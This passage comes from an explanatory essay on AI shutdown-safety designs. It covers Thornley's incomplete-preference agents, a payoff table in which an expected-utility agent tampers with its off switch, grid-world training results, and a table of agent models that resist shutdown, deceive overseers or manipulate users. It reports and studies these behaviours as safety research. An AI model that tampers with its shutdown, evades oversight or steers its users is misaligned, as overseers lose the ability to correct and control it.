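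The design also needs a rule for gambles. Roughly, the agent compares two plans separately for each possible shutdown time and rejects a plan that does worse at every one. In the earlier off-switch example, finishing the job is worth 100, an early shutdown is worth 0, and the chance of an early shutdown is 10%. Suppose that tampering with the switch reduces the agent's payoff by 1 and lowers that chance to 1%.

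| | If shutdown comes early | If the agent finishes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Tamper with it | −1 | 99 | 98 |

An expected utility maximiser tampers, because its expected utility is 98 if it tampers and 90 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent doesn't tamper, because tampering leaves it 1 unit worse off whether or not shutdown comes early. Tampering's only benefit is making a longer run more likely, which the agent doesn't value.

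The rule doesn't forbid tampering that has no downside for the agent, and the agent will tamper if doing so brings some other benefit no matter when shutdown comes. The design also addresses only shutdown, so the agent might still do a lot of harm while running.

The rule for gambles answers Wentworth's worry that an agent with incomplete preferences might still prevent people from pressing the switch, as long as the agent has to give up something to prevent them. Incomplete preferences alone don't answer it, so the safety of the design depends at least as much on the rule as on the preferences.

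In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents in small grid worlds. An agent earned less for a run of a given length if it had already chosen that length often. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs at random while still pursuing their goal well within each run. This shows that training can produce this behaviour in very simple agents, but not that it would persist in a language model that does long and varied work.

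Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the idea from shutdown to any change of task. Their agent would rank two histories only if the same tasks came up at the same times in both. The assistant that could raise its score from 40 to 81 by steering its user towards easy requests would then have no reason to do so, because the histories with and without steering contain different requests and it wouldn't prefer either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see an advantage for a user who has no settled preference between two careers, since an assistant that leaves those careers unranked would not push the user towards one, as an assistant with a complete ranking might.

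They allow for solutions other than gaps. Developers might also make a system uncertain about what people want, or balance its utilities so that it gains nothing from a change of task. They warn that the training method used in the grid worlds may not work for changes of task.

### What each model predicts

The table compares these models of an AI agent with the classic one. Each prediction assumes that the agent is capable enough to understand its situation. Each observation would count against the model without refuting it.

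| Model of the agent | Shutdown | Resources | Oversight | Observation that would count against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximiser with a lasting goal | Resists if the gain outweighs the cost | Acquires them when they help its goal | Evades or deceives people who might interfere | It passes up cheap, safe chances to advance its goal in situations it believes are real |
| Tool or bounded service | Stops when the task or the budget ends | Uses only what it receives | Makes no attempt to influence it | It exceeds its limits or tries to choose its own tasks |
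| Learned character | Depends on the character | Seeks them if the character is power-hungry | May behave well in tests and badly elsewhere | Its behaviour follows the rewards and hardly changes when its role or instructions change |
| Humanlike competitor | Resists if it expects hostility | Competes for them, but may trade | Cooperates if it expects fair treatment | Its behaviour doesn't depend on how it expects people to treat it |
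| Agent whose goals change with context | Resists in some situations and not in others | May gather them and then abandon them | Behaves differently from one setting to another | It pursues one outcome through many unfamiliar situations |
| Far more capable agent with little regard for people | Prevents it if it gets in the way | Takes what it can use, including what people need | Bypasses it | It leaves useful resources alone although people couldn't defend them |
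| Agent with deliberate gaps about shutdown | Pays nothing to avoid it or bring it about | May acquire them while it runs | Leaves the off switch alone if tampering is costly, but may resist other controls | It accepts a cost to change when it is switched off |
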